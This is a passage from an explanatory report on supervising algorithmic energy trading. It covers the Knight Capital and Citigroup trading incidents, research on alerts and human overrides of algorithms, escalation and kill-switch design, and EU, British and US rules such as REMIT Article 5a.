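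From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent emails that named the order router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent one every 55 seconds on average until the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them. The wording wouldn't have helped much, since an employee who knew that Knight had abandoned Power Peg might have been reassured to read that it was disabled.

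Over the next 45 minutes, the software made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Senior staff saw a large position building soon after the opening, but their monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so staff had to know that the account's limit was $2 million to recognise a breach. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold.

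Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too. The firm lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million per minute of trading, and agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, as the SEC (2013) announced.

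The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by making the emails part of its monitoring, or by having a second technician check the servers. The server check looks more dependable, because it would have worked even if nobody understood the emails.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup in London intended to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024). The trader saw the first 18 warnings.

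A data fault then hid the mistake. The trader checked the order's value in a field that needed a price from an outside feed, and the feed was unavailable. The software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 lines visible at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them concerned limits that no trader could override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list and stated only that the software couldn't find the total because market data were missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was nearly 3,400 times the intended amount.

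The people who should have caught the error afterwards also missed it. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the warnings appeared. The covering desk didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was answering clients' questions about a sudden fall in the market and phoning other desks to find out what had caused it. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31 and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

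By then the trader had found the mistake without help. At 09:07 a risk screen showed that the desk had sold far more than it should have, and at 09:10 the trader cancelled the rest. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million.

The FCA called the pop-up poorly designed, but thought the main failure was the lack of a limit on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket, whether or not anyone had read the warnings.

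### Remedies that researchers have tested

Breaks and feedback have the best experimental support as ways to sustain attention. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A firm could therefore rotate its staff, but it has little reason to expect that asking them to concentrate will help much.

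Feedback is harder to provide on a trading desk, because an operator can't learn much from one real fault every ten days. A firm could insert test alerts and tell the operator which ones they had caught. This would resemble the feedback in the 2026 experiment, but participants there judged an item every 1.2 seconds, and nobody has shown that feedback still helps with only one or two tests a shift. The test alerts would also add to the operator's load.

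The evidence only partly supports reducing the number of alerts. Engineers can do it, but the driving experiments leave it uncertain whether people then respond better to the alerts that remain. Filtering can also hide a serious problem. The software used by Citigroup's second monitoring team removed 97% of the suspension alerts, and with them most of the evidence that something enormous had happened. A firm should judge a filter by the faults that people still catch, not by the number of alerts it removes.

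### Remedies that are only recommended

Safety regulators and industry standards recommend that every alert have a defined response. For the wind firm, a useful alert might read: "Wind forecast unchanged since 14:10. Turbines producing 15 MW less than forecast. Call the supplier, and buy by hand if no new forecast arrives before 17:00." This is easier to act on than "Power Peg disabled", though none of the experiments above compared the two kinds of message. But the radiologists did worst when they received a specific suggestion that was wrong, so an alert should show the measurements behind its stated cause, and the operator should be able to check them.

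Forced acknowledgement means work can't continue until someone responds to the alert. The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders dismiss warnings without scrolling through them. But reading the whole list would have meant another 39 screens, and most people would probably have clicked through those too. The last box, which showed the $196 billion, already required a click and didn't stop the order. A plausible but untested design is to ask the trader to type the intended total, so that the software can compare the two figures. That would be harder to do without thinking.

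Acknowledgements also let the software escalate a serious alert to a second person by phone if nobody responds within, say, five minutes. Citigroup's monitoring team, by contrast, sent an email and waited four hours.

Svensson recommends regular training so that control-room staff can still work manually when systems fail. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A firm could write down such guidance and practise it. Neither Svensson nor the SEC tested whether drills improve the response to a real fault. Drills can also cause faults. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one desk was still using test data from a weekend exercise when trading began on Monday. A good drill should include some wrong advice from the software, because staff who practise only with correct advice may come to trust the software as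 the radiologists did.

The only evidence for handover notes comes from incidents. Citigroup's covering desk normally watched clients' orders, and the stand-in who submitted Kinect's bid in Finland didn't know about the error in the forecast. A short note could list the normal trading volume, open positions, known data faults, any silenced alerts and the person to call. It would have given both stand-ins something to compare the numbers with, though they might not have read it on a busy morning. A note also can't replace missing staff, and Citigroup's monitoring team had had a vacancy for a year.

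Limits that nobody on the desk can override don't depend on anyone's attention, so the FCA gave them more weight than the pop-up, but they still need maintenance. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup relaxed one control so that it suspended an order after a price move of 15% instead of 5%. Nobody reviewed the setting for more than two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control stopped only eight of the 284 orders. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days later.

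## Do human overrides improve results?

No energy trading firm seems to have published how many times its operators overrode the software or how much those overrides earned. The best evidence comes from companies that use software to forecast demand or set prices. When their staff change the software's output, results improve in some cases and worsen in others, and the average effect depends heavily on who makes the changes and why.

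### What energy markets reveal

Australia's National Electricity Market has the most detailed public records. Power stations and batteries there offer their output in ten price bands and can revise an offer until its five-minute interval begins (Modo Energy, 2025). The Australian Energy Regulator's guideline requires a stated reason for each of these revisions, called rebids (AER, 2026).

The reasons don't show whether a person or an algorithm changed the bid. AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) attributes the "vast majority" of rebids by renewables and batteries to automatic bidding, but gives no percentage. In March 2026 the regulator consulted on adding the letters "AB" to the reason for any automatic bid. SEC Energy, the bidding software company Fluence and the battery owner Neoen each responded in a *Submission to the Rebidding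 and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026). SEC Energy welcomed the idea as simple and effective. Fluence expected many firms to put "AB" on every bid. Neoen pointed out that the same tool may write a whole bid or only fill in minor fields of a bid that a person wrote. AER (2026) later postponed the revision, so the code isn't in use.

In WattClarity's *How the NEM BESS fleet is operating on peak days*, Matt Grover of Fluence looks for signs of human traders in public data from three days of very high prices in June 2025. Grover infers their involvement from unusually few rebids and from bids confined to narrow price ranges. On 12 June, most batteries in Victoria sold at around A$10,000 per MWh and had run out of energy by the time the price reached the market's cap of A$17,500. On 18 June, several held back early in the evening, apparently hoping for another such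 peak, and missed the day's best prices. The Victorian batteries sold only about half their available energy in the most expensive 75 minutes. On 26 June, many accepted A$9,000 instead of waiting for a possible A$15,000.

Human judgement appears to have worsened the result on 18 June, but the data don't show what the algorithms would have done alone. Comparing each battery with a perfect seller would also be misleading. On 12 June, most Victorian batteries scored under 50% on that measure, although Grover thinks their traders were satisfied. The price would not have reached the cap that day if one or two more batteries had still had energy to sell.

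Comparing batteries doesn't isolate the effect of human intervention either. From January to April 2026, the top battery in each region captured 1.4 to 3 times the bottom one's share of available revenue, according to Modo Energy's *NEM battery bidding* (2026), but differences in location, size and appetite for risk contribute to that gap. A purely manual comparison group is also hard to find, because batteries, wind and solar farms probably all rely heavily on bidding platforms, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*. One project described in WattClarity's *automated bidding* runs a deliberately naive bidding program alongside six real batteries as a common benchmark, but this can't separate the traders' contribution from that of their software.

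In Europe, Lally's account of March 2018 comes closest to a public comparison, but it has no profit figures. Montel favours more human intervention under stress, but it also lists overconfidence and recent experience among the things that distort traders' judgement.

### Forecasts that planners changed

Companies that forecast demand for their products keep much better records. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software made each forecast, and planners could then change it. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

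*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same research, reports that planners at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer's planners changed 14% in one product group and 8% in the other. In the table, a change counts as small if it is below the median for changes in the same direction at the same company.

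| Changes | Median error before | Median error after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

The retailer's planners doubled the median error when they raised a forecast. Their small upward changes were in the right direction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The size of a change probably matters because planners make a large one only when they have solid information, such as a confirmed promotion. Making the small changes bigger would therefore not improve them.

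### Two retailers that tested overrides

When the software's decision affects the outcome, as a price does, observing overrides can't show what would have happened without them, but an experiment can. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at a car parts retailer. Allowing merchants to override the company's decision tool significantly reduced profitability overall. However, the merchants' decisions were better than the tool's for products whose sales were still growing, and worse for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from.

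The fashion retailer Zalando ran two larger experiments. Algorithms price most of its products, and managers can override them with bigger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and affected about 15% of revenue. This setup is closer to a trading desk than those in most research, because the algorithm acts by default and people step in only where they choose.

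In the first experiment, the company's software predicted how each proposed override would change the profit margin compared with the algorithm's own price. The company took the half with the worst predictions, covering almost 33,000 products, and blocked a random selection of these overrides for 15 days without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase looks so large partly because these products earned little to begin with.

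In the second experiment, which covered 650,000 products for 13 days, the researchers blocked overrides at random, regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%, but the overall change in profit was not statistically significant. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, though that increase could have been chance. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and 13 days is a short time to judge discounts meant to clear stock.

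Zalando's managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm couldn't account for, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm set a different one for each. An energy trader makes a similar mistake by stopping automated trading for all 96 quarter-hours of a day because one looks wrong.

A trading firm could copy the ranking and show operators the software's estimated cost of an override. It should not let the ranking block overrides automatically, because the ranking relies on the algorithm's own forecast and could reject a necessary purchase when that forecast has stopped updating.

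Short experiments may also miss the failures that justify having overrides. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny. If such a failure happens once every five years, a two-week experiment will almost certainly miss it.

### People and AI together

Experiments have tested the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (both measured as Hedges' g).

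The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

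Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell when the AI has misjudged one.

Newer studies mostly confirm this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The margin of error overlaps with the earlier review's, so this doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025)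 notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 in the earlier review showed no overall effect in either direction.

Research from 2026 found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it favours firms giving traders the jobs they do best, such as reading a regulator's order, over asking them to second-guess every trade.

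Human intervention may not improve results even in unfamiliar conditions. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not beat the AI alone on three tasks with cases unlike the AI's training data. But participants in experiments like these usually judge the same text or picture as the software, while a trader in a crisis may have information the model lacks.

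### What good overrides have in common

The strongest common factor in useful overrides is information that the model lacks. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which forecasters often changed statistical forecasts without having any extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random noise. Their changes tended to be useful when they had reliable news of a special event, such as a sales promotion. An operator should therefore hesitate to override an algorithm unless they can name a fact missing from its data. The size of an override is a weaker guide, useful mainly as a sign that the person has such a fact.

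Quick feedback ought to help, but there is less evidence that it does. In one experiment that Fildes and colleagues describe, people kept making harmful changes even though a screen showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. At the manufacturers, 43% of upward changes that followed a change in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction. The Australian traders had feedback within hours, and some may have relied on it too heavily. Holding back on 18 June would have suited the conditions on 12 June, but the two days were different.

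Incentives can also distort an override. In another study cited in the 2006 paper, 92% of forecasters at a multinational believed that organisational politics influenced their forecasts. In Grover's trading example, a trader can take a certain A$1 million or gamble on making A$1.5 million. The gamble is better on average if its chance of success is above two in three, but the trader may take the certain million even when that chance is four in five, because they would have to explain a failure to their boss the next morning. The firm can reduce this pressure by judging the decision on what the trader knew at the time.

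### Losing faith after a mistake

In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms people. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) links this reluctance to a desire for perfect predictions and a low tolerance for errors by software.

Distrusting an algorithm after an error is reasonable if the error is good evidence of a fault, but a single losing trade rarely is. Suppose a sound algorithm loses money on 45% of its trades and a faulty one on 55%. If the chance of a fault was 5% before the trade, one loss raises it to only 6%, which is too low to justify a pause under the 20% threshold in the earlier example. Ten independent losses in a row would raise it to 28%, which is enough.

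Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). People were more likely to follow advice if they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. The paper also reports that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts, which is a concern for trading desks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found little difference between groups with different training. Members of the public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time, and participants from the US military academy at West Point 44.4%. The study didn't test whether participants had lost faith in the algorithm after an error. These findings and the radiologists' trust in bad suggestions can all be true, since the same person may trust software too much before it fails and too little afterwards.

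*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) summarises a 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Some of Fluence's customers can similarly restrict the price range in which the software bids. But in the four-company study, small changes were the ones that often damaged the forecasts. Allowing small changes makes sense if it stops traders from switching off a good algorithm altogether, and if a limit keeps the loss from each change small.

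### Measuring a firm's own overrides

A firm can calculate the value of an override if it records what the algorithm was about to do. The software should save its inputs and intended orders when a person steps in, then keep running on live data without sending orders. The operator should record what they did and why. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, recommends the same combination of records. Many Australian firms may already have the software's part of these records, because the AER accepts automatic logs of each bid's inputs, decision logic and output as a record of the reason for a rebid.

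The value of the override is then the firm's actual profit minus the profit the algorithm would have made. For a wind farm, the comparison can end when the firm settles its imbalance for the hour. For a battery, the firm has to continue the comparison until the actual and simulated batteries hold the same amount of energy, or put a price on the difference. The firm also has to estimate how many of the algorithm's orders would have traded, and at what price, because assuming that they all traded at the recorded price overstates the algorithm's profit.

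Comparing hours with and without overrides would give the wrong answer, because people step in when something unusual is happening. Suppose the firm loses €500 in an average hour with an override and makes €200 in an average hour without one. Overrides appear to cost €700 an hour. But if the algorithm's recorded orders would have lost an average of €900 in the hours with an override, the people saved the firm €400 an hour.

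The firm can't tell from saved orders alone whether operators should step in more often. It also has to score the alerts after which they left the algorithm running. Shift rotas can help, since who is on duty doesn't affect which alerts arrive. If two operators work similar shifts and one overrides three times as often, comparing their profits across all alerts is a fairer test of overriding than looking only at the cases each chose to override.

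An experiment would be even more convincing. A firm could run one on low-stakes overrides of a wind farm's trades, but not in emergencies, when blocking an operator's override would be reckless. The firm would apply the operator's decision in a random half of the affected quarter-hours and let the algorithm keep trading the rest within its normal limits.

### Ten overrides, one success

The next table applies the calculation to ten invented overrides. Each figure is the profit or loss over the period that the override affected.

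| Override | Operator's reason | Algorithm alone | Actual result | Value of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected a higher price | €3,000 | €1,000 | −€2,000 |
| 2 | Expected a higher price | €2,500 | €1,000 | −€1,500 |
| 3 | Algorithm had just lost money | €1,500 | €0 | −€1,500 |
| 4 | Expected a higher price | €4,000 | €1,000 | −€3,000 |
| 5 | Forecast feed had frozen | −€42,000 | −€2,000 | +€40,000 |
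| 6 | Expected a higher price | €500 | −€500 | −€1,000 |
| 7 | Algorithm had just lost money | €2,000 | −€1,000 | −€3,000 |
| 8 | Expected a higher price | €3,500 | €1,000 | −€2,500 |
| 9 | Algorithm had just lost money | €1,000 | −€500 | −€1,500 |
| 10 | Expected a higher price | €2,500 | €500 | −€2,000 |
| Total | | −€21,500 | €500 | +€22,000 |

One of the ten overrides gained €40,000 and the other nine lost €18,000 between them, for a net gain of €22,000, or €2,200 per override. A manager who looks only at the total may encourage more overrides without noticing the nine losses. Banning overrides because only one in ten succeeded would have cost €22,000. The operators also reduced the worst result from a loss of €42,000 to one of €2,000, which might matter more to a small firm than the average.

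Ten cases are too few to show that the true average is positive. With gains and losses of these sizes, overrides break even if one in 21 succeeds. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about one in 400 to almost one in two. If the results kept varying this much, the firm would need about 150 overrides before an average of €2,200 was twice its standard error.

The reasons for the overrides are more useful than the average result. Six overrides made because the operator expected a higher price cost €12,000 in total, and three made in reaction to a recent loss cost €6,000. The only successful override was based on a fact the algorithm didn't have. This suggests a rule that operators may override the algorithm for a data fault but not on a hunch about prices. The firm would have to test that rule on later overrides, because a rule chosen after seeing these ten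 results is bound to fit them.

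## Who can stop trading, who must be told, and what does the law require?

A firm has to decide in advance who may stop trading, who may restart it and whom to call, so that an operator with good grounds to override an algorithm at 3 a.m. doesn't have to find a manager first. EU law leaves most of these choices to the firm. The fullest public advice is in Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), which the power exchange wrote with 19 energy companies and a traders' association.

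### An escalation chain

The table shows one possible chain for the hypothetical wind firm. Times run from the first alert and are invented, except for the regulator's, which comes from REMIT.

| Who | When to call them | Time | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | An alert arrives | 5 minutes | Pause, use the kill switch, trade by hand up to a set volume |
| Senior trader | The operator has stopped an algorithm or can't explain an alert | 10 minutes | Make larger trades by hand, stop the whole desk |
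| Independent risk control | A position or loss passes its limit, or a trader wants a higher limit | 15 minutes | Stop any algorithm against the trader's wishes, refuse the higher limit |
| Technology | A feed or program has failed | 15 minutes | Find and repair the fault |
| Compliance | The firm has traded in error or knows something the market doesn't | 20 minutes | Halt trading, publish a message, decide whether to report |
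| Exchange | The firm can't reach its own orders | At once | Confirm which orders are live |
| Grid operator | The firm can't cover a large shortfall before trading closes | Before delivery | Prepare reserves |
| Regulator | Someone with a duty to report suspects a breach | Without delay, four weeks at most | Investigate |

The operator should be able to stop an algorithm without asking for approval. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its faulty software kept trading, so even a short phone call for approval could have been expensive. In its guide, Nord Pool recommends naming one person to be responsible for triggering the kill switch, because otherwise the algorithm may keep disrupting the market while people confirm the decision. Nord Pool lets each firm decide whether a second person must approve.

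Pausing automated trading doesn't cover a shortfall, so the operator also needs permission to trade by hand, up to perhaps 50 MWh. Without it, they can only wait for the senior trader while the market closes.

Restarting an algorithm requires more caution than stopping one. If the operator stops a sound algorithm, the senior trader can reverse the decision a few minutes later, but restarting a faulty one can repeat the whole loss. Someone other than the person who made the repair should approve the restart, except after a simple feed failure. Nord Pool advises firms to record in advance who gives that approval and how they will confirm that the original problem is gone.

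### What changes at night

Fewer people are awake at night, and the operator may be at home. Nord Pool considers it vital that the kill switch works remotely or has a robust backup, even if the operator loses the internet connection. A firm may pay another company to watch its algorithms overnight, but the firm remains fully responsible for what the algorithms do.

The guide also suggests a dead-man's switch, which regularly prompts the operator to confirm they are present and stops the algorithm if they don't answer. If the prompt appears every 30 minutes and the operator has five minutes to reply, an algorithm can run unattended for at most 35 minutes. For a faulty algorithm losing €300 a minute, that limits the loss to about €10,500. Prompting every ten minutes would cut this to €4,500, but an on-call operator couldn't sleep while having to answer six prompts an hour, so the switch suits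 a staffed night desk better.

For an operator on call, a list of phone numbers is more practical. If each person answers 80% of night calls, the chance of reaching nobody falls from 20% with one number to 0.8% with three (0.2³). With five minutes per attempt, though, the third person hears about the problem at least ten minutes after the first call. The calculation assumes that missed calls are independent, but a phone network outage would affect everyone at once. The software needs a default for when nobody answers, such as allowing only orders that reduce the firm's position.

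### A data fault at 02:10

In the next example, a firm has 1,000 MW of wind farms in Germany. At 02:10, a supplier issues a forecast with timestamps that are an hour too early, so the firm's software overestimates wind output between 06:00 and 07:00 by 150 MW and sells 150 MWh that the firm won't have.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 02:15 | A second supplier's forecast disagrees, and the software phones the operator |
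| 02:20 | The operator pauses the algorithm and cancels its remaining orders without asking anyone |
| 02:25 | The operator calls the senior trader and technology |
| 02:30 | The senior trader stops all trading for that hour, including by hand, and calls compliance |
| 02:45 | Compliance publishes a message about the error |
| 02:50 | The senior trader starts to buy back the 150 MWh |
| 03:40 | Technology confirms that the time stamps are right again |
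| 04:00 | Risk control compares the firm's records with the exchange's and approves the restart |
| Next day | Compliance investigates and decides whether anyone has to file a report |

At 02:30 the firm already knows exactly what it needs to buy, but publishing the error first removes a legal risk. The error may be inside information, which is precise, unpublished information that would probably move prices significantly if it became public. A firm that buys while only it knows about the error risks breaking the ban on insider trading.

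Whether an error counts as inside information depends on its effect on the market. Nord Pool gives two examples in which a firm offers 500 MW too much in the day-ahead auction. In the first, the firm offers the extra volume at €30 per MWh and the market clears at €40, so the extra volume sells and may have moved the price. News of the error could then affect the intraday market. In the second, the firm offers it at €250 and the market clears at €50, so none of it sells and the error is unlikely to matter to anyone else.

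A trader can't do a full analysis at 2:30 a.m., so the guide allows firms to set a tested threshold in advance. An earlier Nord Pool report suggested 100 MW for inside information in the Nordic and Baltic electricity markets, and the guide says firms may consider whether that figure also suits erroneous orders. The German firm would need to test its own threshold, which in this illustration is also 100 MW. Compliance therefore treats the 150 MW sale as inside information.

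The message gives the volume sold in error, the market and the hours affected. Nord Pool's templates have blanks for these details, which saves time. The firm doesn't have to reveal how it plans to correct the position, although other traders can easily guess that it needs to buy. In the illustration, trading across Germany stays open until 05:30, so 20 minutes without trading does little harm. If the alert had come at 05:10, the same delay would have lasted until trading closed.

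### A market event at 17:05

Suppose that a cable importing power to Germany fails at 17:05 and the price for 18:00 to 19:00 doubles to €200. The operator gets a price alert, sees on the exchange's website that others are trading at that price, and finds a notice about the cable. Because the data are correct, the operator allows only orders that reduce the firm's position and calls the senior trader, but doesn't need to involve the technology team.

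The senior trader thinks the price will fall again within the hour and wants to sell more electricity than the limit allows. Risk control has to approve the sale and can refuse, which is the main reason it shouldn't report to the trader. Compliance has little to do, because another company owns the cable and has already published its failure. The exchange and the grid operator also know about the failure.

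The order changes if the firm's own power station fails, because the firm then knows about the outage before the market does and has to publish it. Until it does, a trader who has heard about the outage generally can't trade on that knowledge, apart from a narrow exception for covering the immediate physical loss. Nord Pool advises that an algorithm that never receives the outage data may keep trading if the firm can document that the algorithm didn't use the information. Before the outage is published, overriding the algorithm can therefore carry more legal risk than leaving it running.

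### What Article 5a requires

REMIT had no specific rules for algorithms until a revision took effect on 7 May 2024. The new Article 5a, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to

- have risk controls that suit its business, including trading limits, and prevent erroneous orders and disorderly trading
- test its systems fully and monitor them properly
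- have a plan for continuing its business when a trading system fails
- notify its national regulator and ACER that it trades by algorithm
- keep records for five years and, on request, describe its strategies, limits, controls and tests to the national regulator.

The article doesn't mention an operator, a kill switch or a response time. A firm could probably comply by using fully automatic monitoring overnight if it could show that this suited its business. Nord Pool interprets the monitoring duty mainly as a technical one, in which a person or a system checks that the algorithm works as intended. The guide still recommends monitoring with access to the kill switch whenever the algorithm is active.

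Whether Article 5a covers a firm depends on who decides the details of its orders. According to Nord Pool's summary of ACER's guidance, a program counts if it reacts to the market and decides whether to place an order or sets its timing, price or quantity. ACER also includes software bought from another company and exchange tools that split orders automatically. A signal generator doesn't count if a person executes the trades it suggests. A trader who places every suggested order without checking it would therefore keep the firm outside Article 5a. Such a trader may add little, as with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions from a supposed AI product.

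The penalties are also weaker for poor controls than for the harm they cause. REMIT requires national law to allow maximum fines of at least 15% of a company's annual turnover for insider trading and market manipulation, 2% for failing to publish inside information or to report a suspicion, and 1% for breaching the rules on data reporting and registration. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine for manipulation must therefore be at least €30 million. The regulation sets no such figure for breaches of Article 5a, although member states must still provide effective penalties for them.

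### Stricter rules for financial firms

Since 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has imposed much more detailed duties on investment firms. The table compares the two sets of rules on the points that matter most to an operator.

| Subject | REMIT Article 5a | Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | The firm must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
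| Alerts | No time limit | Within five seconds of the event |
| Who monitors | Not specified | The trader in charge and an independent risk function, in real time |
| Contact outside trading hours | Not mentioned | The firm must test it periodically |
| Repeated executions | Not mentioned | The system disables itself until a designated person switches it back on |
| Continuity plan | Required | Required, with a test every year |

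The five-second limit applies to the software. People only have to respond "in a timely manner", so a firm can meet the limit and still take 20 minutes to act. The limit also concerns what the algorithm does, so it can't speed up the detection of a frozen forecast that should update every 15 minutes.

Independent monitoring is the more valuable requirement, because it brings in someone who can challenge the trader and doesn't answer to them. The European Commission's rules also require compliance staff to have access to the kill switch, or constant contact with the people who do. If a pre-trade control blocks an order that a trader still wants to send, risk management has to check the order and a designated person has to authorise it. If that rule had applied to Kinect and a volume limit had blocked its bid, the stand-in could not have submitted the bid alone.

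These rules apply to trading in financial instruments, such as power futures on a regulated exchange, but normally not to day-ahead and intraday electricity contracts. Many producers and suppliers don't need a financial licence, because trading derivatives is a sideline to their main business. But MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, still applies its algorithmic trading requirements to these firms if they are direct members of a regulated exchange. A company may therefore need alerts within five seconds on its futures desk but not on its intraday desk. For spot trading, Nord Pool recommends several measures taken from the financial rules, including price limits and an annual review, but doesn't require them.

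Supervision is divided in the same way. ACER (2025) explains that REMIT covers abuse in physical energy products, while the Market Abuse Regulation covers abuse in energy products classed as financial instruments. In November 2025, energy and financial regulators met to discuss manipulation by algorithms and the first cases national authorities had referred to prosecutors.

### British and American rules

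Great Britain kept the financial rules when it left the EU, so investment firms there still need a kill switch and independent monitoring. In 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how ten trading firms met these requirements. Article 5a came after Brexit, so it doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the energy regulator Ofgem enforces an older version of REMIT. A British firm that trades only physical power therefore has no equivalent list of duties for its algorithms, although the ban on manipulation still applies.

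In the United States, the futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed detailed rules for traders who use algorithms but withdrew the proposal in 2020. It instead requires exchanges to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading. The federal rule against manipulation in physical electricity and gas markets covers only intentional or reckless conduct, so an honest typing error wouldn't normally breach it. Carelessness can still be punished in other ways. For example, the CFTC fined Interactive Brokers for failing to supervise its systems diligently when oil prices went negative.

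### After an erroneous order

In the EU, by contrast, an honest mistake can count as market manipulation, as in the Kinect case. An order can qualify if it secures an artificial price or sends a misleading signal, and according to Nord Pool's guide, ACER holds that neither requires intent. An erroneous order that never trades and that nobody notices does not qualify, because it misleads no one.

On the Nord Pool intraday market in September 2022, the Lithuanian grid operator, Litgrid, mistakenly offered to sell a large amount of electricity that it couldn't supply. The volume sold for one hour was far above normal, according to the Lithuanian energy regulator (NERC, 2026). The sale left Lithuania's power system short of electricity, so the Baltic balancing market had to supply more. This raised the price of balancing energy, which affected the imbalance price that other firms paid.

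NERC concluded that the order could have misled the market and had produced an artificial price for balancing energy. It fined Litgrid €21,500 about three and a half years after the order. NERC took into account that the error was brief and that Litgrid had told the market about it, cooperated, and taken steps to prevent another.

The case also shows that expertise does little to prevent mistakes. AST (2024), the Latvian grid operator, explains that the three Baltic grid operators, including Litgrid, run the region's balancing markets and must themselves watch for manipulation and report it. ACER gives another example, that of EDF Trading, an experienced company. The French energy regulator's sanctions committee concluded that the company's erroneous orders had probably sent misleading signals about supply and demand.

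After such an error, a firm must first limit the damage. The Dutch regulator ACM tells firms to cancel an erroneous order as quickly as possible, though they can cancel only the part that hasn't traded. The firm must then decide whether the error is inside information and, if so, publish it on an approved platform before trading to correct its position. Publishing can also reduce the penalty, as it did for Litgrid.

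According to Nord Pool, most firms that publish a message don't also have to contact the exchange or the regulator, unless the exchange's own rules require a call. However, exchanges, brokers and firms that execute trades professionally must report any order they reasonably suspect of breaching the bans on insider trading and manipulation. Under REMIT, they have at most four weeks from the day they become aware of it. A trading company in this group may have to report its own mistake.

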